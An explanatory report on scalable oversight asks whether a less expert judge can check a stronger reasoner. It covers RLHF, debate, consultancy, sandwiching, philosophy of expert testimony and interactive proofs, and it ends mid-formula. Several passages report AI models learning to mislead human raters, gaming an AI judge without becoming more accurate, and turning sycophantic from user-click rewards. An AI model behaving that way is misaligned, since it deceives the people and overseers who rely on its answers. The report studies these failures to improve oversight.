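# Whether a less competent judge can check a more competent reasoner's argument, and how much background the judge needs

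## The question, the parties and how it is tested

People often have to accept or reject an argument in a subject they do not know, as when a juror hears a ballistics expert or a patient hears a surgeon. The expert can explain things during the conversation, but may be mistaken or may want to mislead. Researchers in AI safety took up this old problem in the late 2010s because they expect people to supervise AI systems that know more and reason better than their supervisors do. In this report, the *judge* is the party who must decide and the *expert* is the party who argues; either may be a person or an AI system. The *background* of an argument is the facts, concepts or methods it takes for granted, and *gap-filling* means supplying missing background during the exchange, as the need appears.

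In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues imagine someone who hires a physicist to answer physics questions and pays according to how good the answers look to a layperson. They expect the physicist to give lazy and incorrect answers.

One of the test questions shows how a layperson can fail to reward a correct answer. An ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in a glass of water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the meltwater exactly fills the space the ice took up below the surface. But it is just as easy to write that the level falls because the bubble takes up room under water and its air escapes as the ice melts. A layperson who finds both answers equally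 good will pay the same for both, so the physicist gains nothing by taking the trouble to be right.

Let *a* be the share of the physicist's answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers the layperson approves, and *f* the share of wrong answers the layperson approves. The layperson then approves *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f* of all answers. Getting more answers right raises approval only in proportion to *t* − *f*, which measures how well the layperson can tell right from wrong. The physicist also has an incentive to make wrong answers look better, because this raises *f* and therefore approval.

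Training an AI system on human approval has the same structure. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the first model towards outputs with high predicted ratings. Only the raters' judgments can favour true outputs over false ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if raters cannot tell the two apart, the model learns to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a system trained this way might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people prefer.

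Two studies have measured this effect. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and gave human raters three minutes per answer. In one version of the experiment, approval rose by 6 points after training while correctness barely changed, and the rate at which raters approved wrong answers (the *f* above) rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The raters had the story but too little time to read it, which explains part of their weakness. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used an AI judge with no answer key instead of human raters. On school arithmetic problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Zhou had suppressed the written reasoning of the model being judged to keep its accuracy low. With reasoning allowed, the gap between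 pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 0.1, as expected from the formula, because a model that is seldom wrong produces few wrong answers for the judge to pass.

Something similar happened in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signal. The model became noticeably more flattering, and the company began withdrawing the update three days after release. OpenAI thinks the clicks were one of several causes. The small trial before launch had looked fine because its users liked the model.

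### Understanding, checking and trusting

A layperson who has to rule on the ice cube could understand the answer, check it or trust the physicist. Understanding it would mean learning enough about buoyancy to see why the water level doesn't change, and the layperson could then also answer the next question, about an ice cube with a nail in it, without help. Checking it would mean marking the water line on the glass and waiting. Trusting the physicist would mean going by their degree and apparent lack of any reason to lie.

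Checking an argument does not require understanding it. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) discusses a recent example from mathematics, a proof generated by an OpenAI system that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time under smooth external forcing. OpenAI released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against the axioms. The check establishes that the result holds, so a person may accept it without knowing why. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) observes that when people could confirm a proof only by reading it, they gained understanding as a by-product of checking. With an exact checker, they can confirm a proof without gaining that understanding.

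Outside mathematics, the judge usually has to do the checking personally, one piece at a time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a conference organiser who must decide whether a long schedule drawn up by an AI system is free of conflicts. The organiser picks speaker and room requirements at random and compares them with fixed records. Each comparison counts as evidence because it has a known chance of exposing a conflict if there is one, whatever the system replies. A question that only asks the system to clarify something has no such chance, and Zhang and colleagues give it no weight as evidence, though it may help the organiser choose what to check next. Much of what feels like checking in an ordinary conversation with an expert does not meet this standard.

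Trust depends on facts about the speaker. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber and colleagues (2010) separate a speaker's competence from the speaker's interests and honesty. They argue that interests and honesty are the bigger problem, because a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly. The physicist is competent, but the pay makes the answers unreliable.

In practice, judges easily stop checking an argument and start trusting it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant for verifying facts. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, confidence and explanation, and their trust was better placed when it displayed only search results and evidence. AI judges did the same in some of the model pairings in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where they verified far less after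 a second model supplied a critique, which they treated as testimony.

### What the expert has that the judge lacks

Sometimes an expert knows more than the judge only because the expert has seen information the judge hasn't. Michael and colleagues built their experiment on this kind of *information gap*. Two debaters read a science-fiction story of about 28,000 characters. The judge, who had not read it, had to answer a hard question about it using the debaters' arguments and short quotations marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, general knowledge was almost no help. In 91% of the debates, the judges started out between 45% and 55% sure of either answer.

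The judge can see the whole ice cube question, but the physicist has better concepts and reasons better with them, which makes this an *ability gap*. Barnes and colleagues had also tried questions about hidden texts, but settled on physics partly because they wanted concepts that would be unfamiliar and confusing to the judge.

Debaters can close an information gap by quoting what the judge hasn't seen. Michael and colleagues note that their debaters could have revealed the whole story with unlimited rounds, so they penalized the judge slightly for each extra round. A method that does well on hidden stories may still do worse on physics, because quotation can't close a gap in ability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection to the earlier experiments and adds tasks in mathematics, coding and logic where the judge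 sees everything the experts see. An information gap can also be impossible to close when the judge has nothing to check. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of two people who have seen a coin land and cannot usefully argue about it in front of a judge who has not.

Most real cases, including most conversations between a layperson and a chatbot, combine an advantage in knowledge with an advantage in reasoning. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had 507 people judge arguments by the model Claude Opus 4.5 about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). The experimenters hid no text from anyone. The model had more knowledge of these topics than its judges and may also have reasoned better about them,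 and the design does not separate the two advantages.

### Consultancy, debate and scalable oversight

In *consultancy*, one expert argues for one answer, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline in which the consultant must defend the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. They meant this as a worst-case version of RLHF. A real assistant may well be right more than half the time, so accuracy under this rule is weak evidence of how often people go wrong with the assistants they use. Kenton and colleagues also ran *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Apart from the even split, consultancy is an ordinary situation. As Zhang and colleagues point out, anyone who reads a model's answer and asks follow-up questions before accepting it is acting as the judge in a consultancy.

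In *debate*, two equally capable experts argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI systems, with the human verdict as the reward. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a system that recommends a holiday in Bali. A second system objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the first replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller does not have to know which considerations matter, because each system has a reason to raise whatever weakens the other's case. The hope is that the argument most convincing to the judge will then be the true one, which depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. Judges have mostly been more accurate in debates than in consultancies, and idealised debates have strong mathematical guarantees, but whether lies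 are harder to tell than to refute for a given judge and subject has to be tested.

Both arrangements belong to the study of *scalable oversight*, a term with two definitions. Dario Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making a limited amount of human supervision go far enough to train an AI system. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), use it for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The second definition is the relevant one for a judge who lacks background. Scalable oversight is so far mainly a research field. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

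### Sandwiching

These methods are meant for situations in which nobody can check the answers, so nobody can tell whether the methods worked. In her 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, which she called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. They then test whether the less capable group, working with the model, can reproduce the more capable group's judgments. For example, people who cannot program might try to get a model to write code as good as professional engineers would get from it.

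Bowman and colleagues' rules let the non-experts use the model however they like but bar any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. The experts assess how well the non-experts did at the end. In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues used answer keys instead of experts, a shortcut most later studies also take. People chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering exam questions or questions about a story they had too little time to read. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone.

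The design requires participants who are not experts and a model that still makes mistakes. Bowman and colleagues dropped one of the five participants in each group because that person, unaided, scored too far above the others to count as a non-expert (84% against 57% on the exam questions). *Confirmation bias* (2025), a follow-up with human judges, found no overall gain from extra assistance over simply consulting the model. One difficulty was that the model was already highly accurate, which left little to correct.

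The experimenter has to know the right answer, because otherwise the experiment can only record whether the expert persuaded the judge. The judge must not know it beforehand, because a correct answer from a judge who already knew it would not show whether the exchange helped. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had their judges answer without any help, and Carro and colleagues recorded what each person believed before reading the debate.

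Experimenters may also need more than an answer key. Barnes and colleagues tried a question about the odd behaviour of a Slinky, the toy spring. Videos showed what the spring does, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why, so nobody could say which steps of an argument about it were sound. Other questions turned out to be underspecified when someone tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it.

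In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael argues that if a method lifts non-experts to the level of experts in a sandwiching experiment, that is some evidence that it would also lift experts above their own level. Sandwiching can't test this extrapolation, because there is no group with more expertise to check the experts' results.

How far a judge can check an expert's argument during an exchange depends on what the judge can check with no background and what the expert must convey before a check means anything. A layperson who has never heard of buoyancy can still notice that a physicist has contradicted an earlier answer. For other checks, the expert must convey at least the claim itself. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes the claim that an author makes in words from the artefact that a computer runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical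 script. When a proof checker accepts a proof, its verdict is reliable for the formal theorem, but that theorem may differ from the author's claim. A judge who cannot compare the two cannot tell whether the verdict applies to the claim.

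## Whether a layperson can judge an expert at all

Some philosophers and lawyers doubt that a layperson can judge an expert at all. They argue that telling a good argument from a bad one in a field takes knowledge of that field, which a layperson by definition lacks. So when two experts disagree, a layperson cannot decide between them on the strength of their arguments. The layperson could try to judge the experts themselves, but recognising a real expert also takes knowledge of the field. They conclude that any choice the layperson makes between the two is arbitrary, even if it happens to be right.

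### From Plato's physician to the jury

The oldest version of this problem is in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether someone with a general knowledge of what knowledge is could use it to pick out the people who really know things. He concludes that this person could not tell a physician who knows medicine from one who only pretends to, or who wrongly believes he does, because only another physician can judge whether a physician is right about health and disease. If Socrates is correct, a judge who is clever or trained in logic still cannot test a physician without knowing medicine.

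Learned Hand, later a famous American federal judge, applied similar reasoning to juries in a 1901 article on expert witnesses. A court calls an expert because the jurors lack some specialised knowledge. If the two sides' experts contradict each other, the jurors have to settle a dispute about the matters they needed help with. Saks (2023) calls this the "expert dilemma" and thinks falling back on the witnesses' credibility is "more of an illusion than a solution". Hand pointed out that earlier courts had put people with relevant experience on the jury or taken advice from skilled people of their own choosing. He thought history explained the switch to expert witnesses but didn't justify it. By 1911 Hand was a judge, and he complained in an opinion quoted in Dillon's *Expertise on Trial* (2018) that courts were still blundering along without impartial scientific help.

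The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a layperson may not have done the research behind an expert's claim, may be unable to do it, and perhaps could never learn to. The layperson may also be unable to assess the evidence from that research, or even to understand it. Good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. A patient who suspects that a doctor is incompetent would usually need a doctor's knowledge to find out. The patient may raise a devastating objection, but only experts can tell whether it is devastating. A rational layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection is bad even though it still looks good.

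Hardwig defends trust in experts by arguing that a belief can be rational if the believer has good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Scientists depend on this kind of trust too. His example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. He thinks a layperson may refuse to defer if the expert seems to be lying, biased or giving in to pressure from colleagues. But when even the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson must either suspend belief or choose on a basis that isn't rational. This doesn't solve Hand's problem, because a jury has to reach a verdict.

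In *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process* (1998), the legal scholar Scott Brewer imagines two groups of mathematicians who disagree about whether Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, and a panel of twelve non-mathematicians who hear both sides and decide. Few people would trust the panel's decision, yet Brewer finds the way courts handle scientific testimony disturbingly similar to this procedure.

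Dillon explains how Brewer rules out each way such a panel might choose. Its members cannot second-guess the mathematics, because they don't understand it. They can look for general faults such as self-contradiction, but only a small share of an expert's mistakes will be that obvious. An expert's manner has no particular connection with being right. If the panel relies on credentials, someone has to decide which ones count, and if other experts decide, the same question arises about their credentials. Opposing witnesses also often have equally good credentials.

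Brewer concludes that when sincere experts with roughly equal credentials contradict each other, a non-expert will on average do no better than a coin toss. He considers a verdict reached this way illegitimate even if it is correct. He proposes giving such decisions to people with both legal authority and scientific training.

### Goldman's reply

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether laypeople can have good grounds for believing one expert over another without becoming experts themselves. He thinks they sometimes can, because they can usually assess some part of an expert's argument. Goldman calls a statement *esoteric* if it belongs to the field and the layperson cannot tell whether it is true, because they don't know the terms or have no way to find out. A statement is *exoteric* if the layperson may be able to assess it, now or later. In the dispute about the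 melting ice cube, the principle that a floating object displaces its own weight of water is esoteric to someone who has never studied physics. The statement that the water has risen above the mark on the glass is exoteric once the ice has melted.

A listener has *direct* justification for a conclusion if the listener is justified in believing the premises and in believing that they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a layperson will seldom get this when experts disagree, because many of their premises are esoteric. *Indirect* justification comes from judging the speaker instead of the argument. Suppose one expert answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves objections unanswered. The layperson cannot assess the answers, but the pattern is some sign that the first expert knows the subject better and so is more likely to be right. Goldman thinks Hardwig gave too little attention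 to the possibility that a layperson who lacks the experts' reasons may still have reasons for thinking that one expert's are better than the other's.

Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

### Two toxicologists against two others

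Dillon shows how useful these sources are with a dispute adapted from *General Electric v. Joiner*, a 1997 US Supreme Court case. In Dillon's version, a juror has to choose between two pairs of experts. Bob, a 37-year-old chain smoker with a family history of lung cancer, worked for 18 years as a municipal electrician. The job regularly exposed him to polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), chemicals used in electrical transformers. He now has lung cancer and blames the PCBs. Two professors of medicine, both nationally recognised toxicologists, find this plausible, citing experiments on mice and a new analysis of data from human populations. Most scientists do not believe that PCBs cause lung cancer in people, and two equally well-qualified doctors have read the same studies and reached the opposite conclusion from the professors.

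**Arguments.** The juror can assess some of what the experts say. In the real case, the Supreme Court noted that one study cited for the plaintiff was about workers exposed to mineral oil and did not mention PCBs. Anyone who can read the study can confirm this and stop counting it as evidence for the claim, without knowing any toxicology. The Court also noted that the mice were infants and the researchers had injected them with massive doses. The juror can confirm that too, but needs a toxicologist to say whether results from such mice are evidence about an adult electrician.

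For the rest, the juror can watch which side leaves objections unanswered. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an expert can nearly always reply, and a juror who cannot tell a real answer from an empty one can only count the replies. Goldman gives even less weight to quick, smooth answers, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing more.

**Agreement.** Most scientists side with the doctors who deny the link. How much this should move the juror depends on how the scientists came to agree. Let *H* be the claim that PCBs do not cause lung cancer in people, and let X and Y be two scientists who believe *H*. On learning what X believes, the juror should multiply the odds on *H* by

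P(X believes *H*, given that *H* is true) ÷ P(X believes *H*, given that *H* is false).

On learning that Y agrees, the juror should multiply the odds again, this time by

P(Y believes *H*, given that X does and *H* is true) ÷ P(Y believes *H*, given that X does and *H* is false).

Suppose each scientist has a 0.8 chance of believing *H* if it is true and a 0.2 chance if it is false. Learning that X believes *H* then multiplies a juror's odds on *H* by 4. If Y worked the question out separately and also believes *H*, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, so a juror who started at even odds is now at 16 to 1. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would agree with X whether or not *H* is true, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, and a thousand more followers of X wouldn't change them. Goldman shows that the same holds if Y follows X only 40% of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X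 when X is wrong as when X is right.

Y's agreement counts even without a separate experiment if Y listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had overlooked, because Y might have caught a mistake. The juror therefore needs to know whether the scientists who reject the PCB link examined the evidence or repeated what a few colleagues told them. A small group of experts who reached their views separately can outweigh a larger group who did not.

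Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about opinions that aren't independent is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof of it needs an illegitimate assumption. Borrowed opinions can carry information in at least one way. If toxicologists rely on X because they have seen X's work hold up, the juror can learn something about X's reliability from how many of them do so. In the calculation above, the followers added nothing partly because the juror already knew X's reliability, which real jurors seldom know.

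American courts have used agreement among scientists as a formal test. Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), scientific evidence had to rest on principles generally accepted in their field. As Dillon explains, a court then has to decide which scientists to count, and a narrow definition of the field tends to favour the side that offers the disputed evidence. In Bob's case, the result might depend on whether the court counted PCB specialists or cancer researchers in general, and a court can hardly choose well between them without knowing something about the subject.

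**Credentials.** Bob's witnesses are tenured professors and the other side's are equally well qualified, so a layperson cannot use credentials to choose between them. This is the situation Brewer had in mind. Credentials would help if one side had called a herbalist instead. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, since institutions certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the institutions consider fundamental. Credentials are therefore of little use in a dispute over whether those methods are sound.

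**Interests and biases.** A juror can often find out who paid for an opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This gap gives an outsider good reason to be more cautious about a favourable study sponsored by a company. It doesn't prove that money distorted anyone's judgment, because companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs that already look promising. If each side in Bob's case pays its own witnesses, knowing who paid will help only if one pair clearly has more to gain, for example because they make their living by testifying. Goldman also warns that a whole field may share a bias, which an outsider will find very hard to detect.

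Goldman thinks an expert's **track record** may be the best source of all. A layperson can check it without sharing the expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time (esoteric, in his terms) may be one that anyone can assess later (exoteric). Only someone with astronomical knowledge can say today whether there will be an eclipse of the sun over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone in the street there will know. People who keep getting such questions right must have some knowledge that others lack, especially if there were too many possible answers for lucky guesses. A layperson can judge someone who repairs cars or treats patients in the same way, by seeing whether the car runs or whether the patients recover faster than untreated ones.

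Track records do little to help Bob's juror. The cause of one person's cancer can never be observed the way an eclipse can, so nobody can score the witnesses' past opinions about causes. Jurors also can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record. Goldman suggests that experts who have proved themselves on checkable questions lend some credibility to the people they train or recommend. That gives the juror a reason to prefer any of the four doctors to a herbalist, but not to prefer one pair of doctors to the other.

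### Where the sceptical argument fails

Bob's juror can still do better than tossing a coin. The mineral oil study weakens the case for a link, and so does the scientific majority, provided that enough of its members examined the evidence themselves. Brewer's conclusion allows for this because it covers only sincere experts with roughly equal credentials, in a dispute where the juror finds nothing else that separates them. If everything the juror can observe is the same on both sides, no method will do better than tossing a coin. The argument doesn't show how many real disputes are like that, which is an empirical question.

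The first premise, that telling good arguments from bad always takes knowledge of the field, is false. The people of Santa Fe could find out who can predict an eclipse, and Socrates' neighbours could notice whose patients survived, without knowing astronomy or medicine. The argument does show that a layperson can't check an expert without some accessible facts that would probably look different if the expert were wrong. These can include the expert's contradiction of an earlier answer, the wording of a cited study, or a later outcome. The sceptic is right about any field that offers no such facts, or none before the layperson has to decide.

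Using the sources on Goldman's list may itself take expertise, so the list can also make the layperson's position look better than it is. A juror has to know whether two scientists' opinions are independent, which field is relevant, and whether an unanswered objection mattered. Ribeiro, in *No Need to Toss a Coin*, rejects the sceptics' conclusion but finds no criterion, or set of criteria, that justifies choosing between experts in every case. Ribeiro holds that different kinds of testimony are reliable for different reasons. The contrast between predicting eclipses and explaining a cancer supports this.

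Dillon is closer to Brewer. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have had to assess for themselves whether an expert's methods are reliable, using signs such as a known error rate or publication after peer review. Dillon reviews studies of how judges do this and concludes that they generally lack the competence, though some of the results conflict. He proposes that courts employ scientists to decide scientific questions before trial and testify at trial. Faigman, in *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy*, wants to bring peer review into the courts for a similar reason. Both proposals bring in people who know the subject, which may well produce better verdicts but doesn't make laypeople better at judging experts. Training the judges would be another remedy.

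### Experts who have to give public reasons

All of this assumes that experts will state their real reasons. Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that demanding reasons that outsiders can follow may change what experts say and do. An expert's real reasons often depend on trained sensitivity and intuition, and outsiders cannot assess them. The philosopher Onora O'Neill warned in 2002 that experts in this position would invent other reasons for the public. Nguyen adds that experts may start doing only what they can defend in lay terms.

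One of Nguyen's examples is Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors. For much of its existence, it based its ratings mainly on how little a charity spent on running costs. Low running costs sound good to a donor who knows nothing about running a charity. To compete for ratings, charities cut these costs so far that they had too few workers to do the job well.

A layperson who accepts only checkable reasons puts similar pressure on an expert to offer reasons that are easy to check, even if better ones are available. Teaching the layperson more is often impractical. Nguyen doubts that any realistic public deliberation would give climatologists time to teach the statistics, climatology and computer modelling that people need to appreciate the case for climate change themselves. This is a strong objection to relying on direct justification, but a weaker one to relying on track records,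 since people can compare old temperature forecasts with the temperatures that followed. Nguyen would still keep public scrutiny, because experts who work out of sight can be biased, careless or corrupt. Each case requires a choice between risking those failings and risking that experts offer worse reasons because they are easier to check.

### Copies of one AI system

Goldman describes followers who take all their opinions from a guru as the guru's clones, and copies of an AI model are nearly literal clones. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, agreement among ten copies makes a random error less likely, but it doesn't help rule out an error that all ten acquired in the same training. Models from different developers may make more varied mistakes, but they can still share errors if they learned from much of the same text. Goldman expects something similar of human experts, because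 people in one field often have the same influences.

Credentials and interests cannot help a judge choose between two copies of the same model that disagree. Any test the model has passed counts equally for both, and both share any tendency to please that it acquired in training. Goldman infers greater expertise from a better performance in argument, but the two copies have the same expertise. If the copy defending one answer regularly does better, that is probably because its answer is easier to defend, which may be because the answer is true or because the judge finds it more appealing.

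Of the ways a layperson can judge a human expert, checking their track record carries over best to AI models. If people later learn the answers to questions that one copy of a model has answered, the results are evidence about every other copy that works under similar conditions. A judge could therefore have a far longer record to go by than any human expert could supply. But it would include only questions that people could eventually settle, and the model may be less reliable on the others.

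## Checking a claim without learning the subject

The sceptics are right about any dispute in which a layperson would observe the same things whether the expert was right or wrong. But sometimes the judge can set up a test that creates an observable difference. Suppose a colour-blind judge has two balls that look identical to them, and an expert with normal sight says that one is red and the other green. The judge holds up a ball in each hand, then puts both hands behind their back and flips a coin out of the expert's sight to decide whether to swap the balls. The judge then holds them up again and asks the expert whether they were swapped.

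An expert who sees two colours always answers correctly. If the balls are the same colour, a bluffing expert can only guess and is right half the time. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or 1 in 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, the judge has very strong evidence that the expert can tell the balls apart, but still doesn't know which one is red.

The strength of the evidence depends on how the judge runs the test. A judge who doesn't use a coin might fall into a pattern that the expert could learn, and a mirror on the wall behind the judge could let a bluffer get every answer right. The test is also evidence only that the expert can tell the balls apart, which someone could do from a scratch on one of them. A judge who cares about colour has to rule out scratches and differences in size, but can do so without colour vision.

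### Interactive proofs

The ball test is a simple *interactive proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed in the 1980s. In their model, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier, an algorithm that can flip coins but has limited time. *Completeness* means that the verifier usually accepts a true claim if the prover defends it honestly. *Soundness* means that the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. In the ball test, the judge accepts a true claim every time and a false one less than once in a million.

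The juror in the PCB case had nothing like soundness to rely on, because a clever or well-paid witness might seem as honest and well informed as a reliable one. The colour-blind judge does not need to know about the expert's honesty, credentials or track record, because every bluffer has the same poor odds of success.

The ball test also has *zero knowledge*, which means that the judge learns nothing from it except that the claim is true. More exactly, the judge could have written a convincing record of the session alone, because the judge knows whether the balls were swapped each time and can easily make up twenty coin flips and twenty correct answers. A film of the session would persuade nobody else, since the two people could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. It persuades the judge only because the judge knows that the swaps were random. Cryptographers value zero knowledge because it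 keeps secrets, but it also shows that a lay judge can have excellent grounds for accepting a claim without any gap-filling.

Similar tests exist for harder problems. Suppose an expert claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, the matrices *A* and *B*, gives the matrix *C*. Zhang and colleagues describe a check that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. The judge writes down a random list *t* of zeros and ones, multiplies *B* by *t*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares this with *C* times *t*. If *C* is correct, the two results always match. If *C* has a wrong entry, at least one position in *t* affects the difference between the two results when it changes from 0 to 1. The results can match for at most one of those two values, so a random list exposes the error at least half the time. For matrices with 20 rows and 20 columns, one check takes 2,340 additions and multiplications,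 compared with 15,600 for working out the product.

### Two experts and one small check

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how much a judge could settle by listening to two opposing experts. To get an exact answer, they replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Without help, such a judge can settle only the class of problems called P. If an expert can give it a solution to check, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as with very large sudokus.

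If two experts take turns and always make the best possible move, the same kind of judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The class includes perfect play in board games of limited length and many counting problems.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are really six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to seven. She gives four for 0 to 7, which is correct, so she has to give three for 8 to 15, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, and Alice has to split it again. She claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob points to the second range. After two more splits, Alice is left claiming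 that 15 is prime. The judge notices that 15 is 3 times 5, and Alice loses.

If Alice had told the truth, her claim about any part Bob pointed to would have been true. The judge has to know what a prime is, add pairs of numbers and, at the end, test whether one number is prime. For numbers up to a trillion, the procedure takes about 40 splits.

Irving and colleagues make a similar point with the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program's move is good, but if another copy of the program plays the other side until the game ends, the novice can count the score. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits by revealing pixels in turn. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels.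 The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not falsify them, so the experiment tested a judge that had less information than the debaters but saw only genuine evidence.

The PSPACE result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Alice must be able to count the primes in any range, and Bob must always know which half of a false count is wrong. If he knows only that the total is wrong, he can't lead the judge to the mistake. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and do not expect any trainable system to solve every problem in PSPACE. The same reservation applies to cross-examination, which in theory extends debate to a larger class of problems, NEXP.

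In theory, a judge who can flip coins can check the same claims with one expert's help as with two experts debating each other. Adi Shamir proved this in 1990, but his method requires writing the whole problem as algebra. Debate requires less, because the experts only have to break a claim into parts until one part is small enough to check.

### How much the judge has to read

A judge has limited time even if each check is easy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must read to be sure of deciding it correctly. These bits can come from the problem or the debate.

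Suppose the answer comes from a calculation with a million steps, each of which combines two earlier results by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob chose, since 2^20 is just over a million. Three more bits give Alice's result for that step and the two earlier results it combines. If the three do not fit the rule, Alice has made a mistake and loses. The judge reads 23 bits in total, while Alice's record is a million bits long. For *m* steps, the judge reads about log₂ *m* + 3 bits, so a trillion steps would take 43.

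Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this slow growth holds for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the problem, the judge must read at least about log₂ *n* bits of the problem and the debate combined, and using randomness barely lowers this minimum.

These figures are not counts of human judgments. Anyone can confirm in a second that 1 AND 0 gives 0, but judging whether a study is sound may take an afternoon. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many such judgments a debate needs, and they assume debaters with unlimited computing power.

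Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, count how many human judgments a check requires. In their example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it. Suppose she identifies 66 such papers. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 papers are sound and support the assumption, so at least 17 of her 66 are unsound or don't support it. Checking one of the 66 at random will then expose her error at least a quarter of the time, and checking 11 leaves less than a 5% chance of missing it.

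If Alice claims only 50 supporting papers, a single bad one could overturn the majority, and finding it might mean reading all 50. Li and colleagues' rules therefore allow Bob to object that her argument is too sensitive to single errors, in which case she loses. Requiring arguments to withstand single errors seems reasonable when each judgment is fallible anyway. But Alice can lose even when her claim is true, if she has no less sensitive argument for it.

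The number of judgments needed grows quickly when an argument has several layers, with a paper's soundness depending on claims that depend on further claims. If the chance of picking a bad part is one in four at each of three layers, the chance of reaching the error on any one attempt is only 1 in 64. Li and colleagues prove that no other rules can do substantially better among those that treat human judgment as a black box, meaning that they use people's verdicts but no information about how people reach them.

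### A judge who makes mistakes

A human judge will sometimes misread a record or compare the wrong two entries. Zhang and colleagues allow for this in their model of the conference organiser who checks an AI system's schedule against fixed records. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the organiser carries out correctly, and let *c* be the lowest chance that the organiser does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the organiser botches. Its chance of passing is therefore at most

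*p* = 1 − *c* × (1 − *q*).

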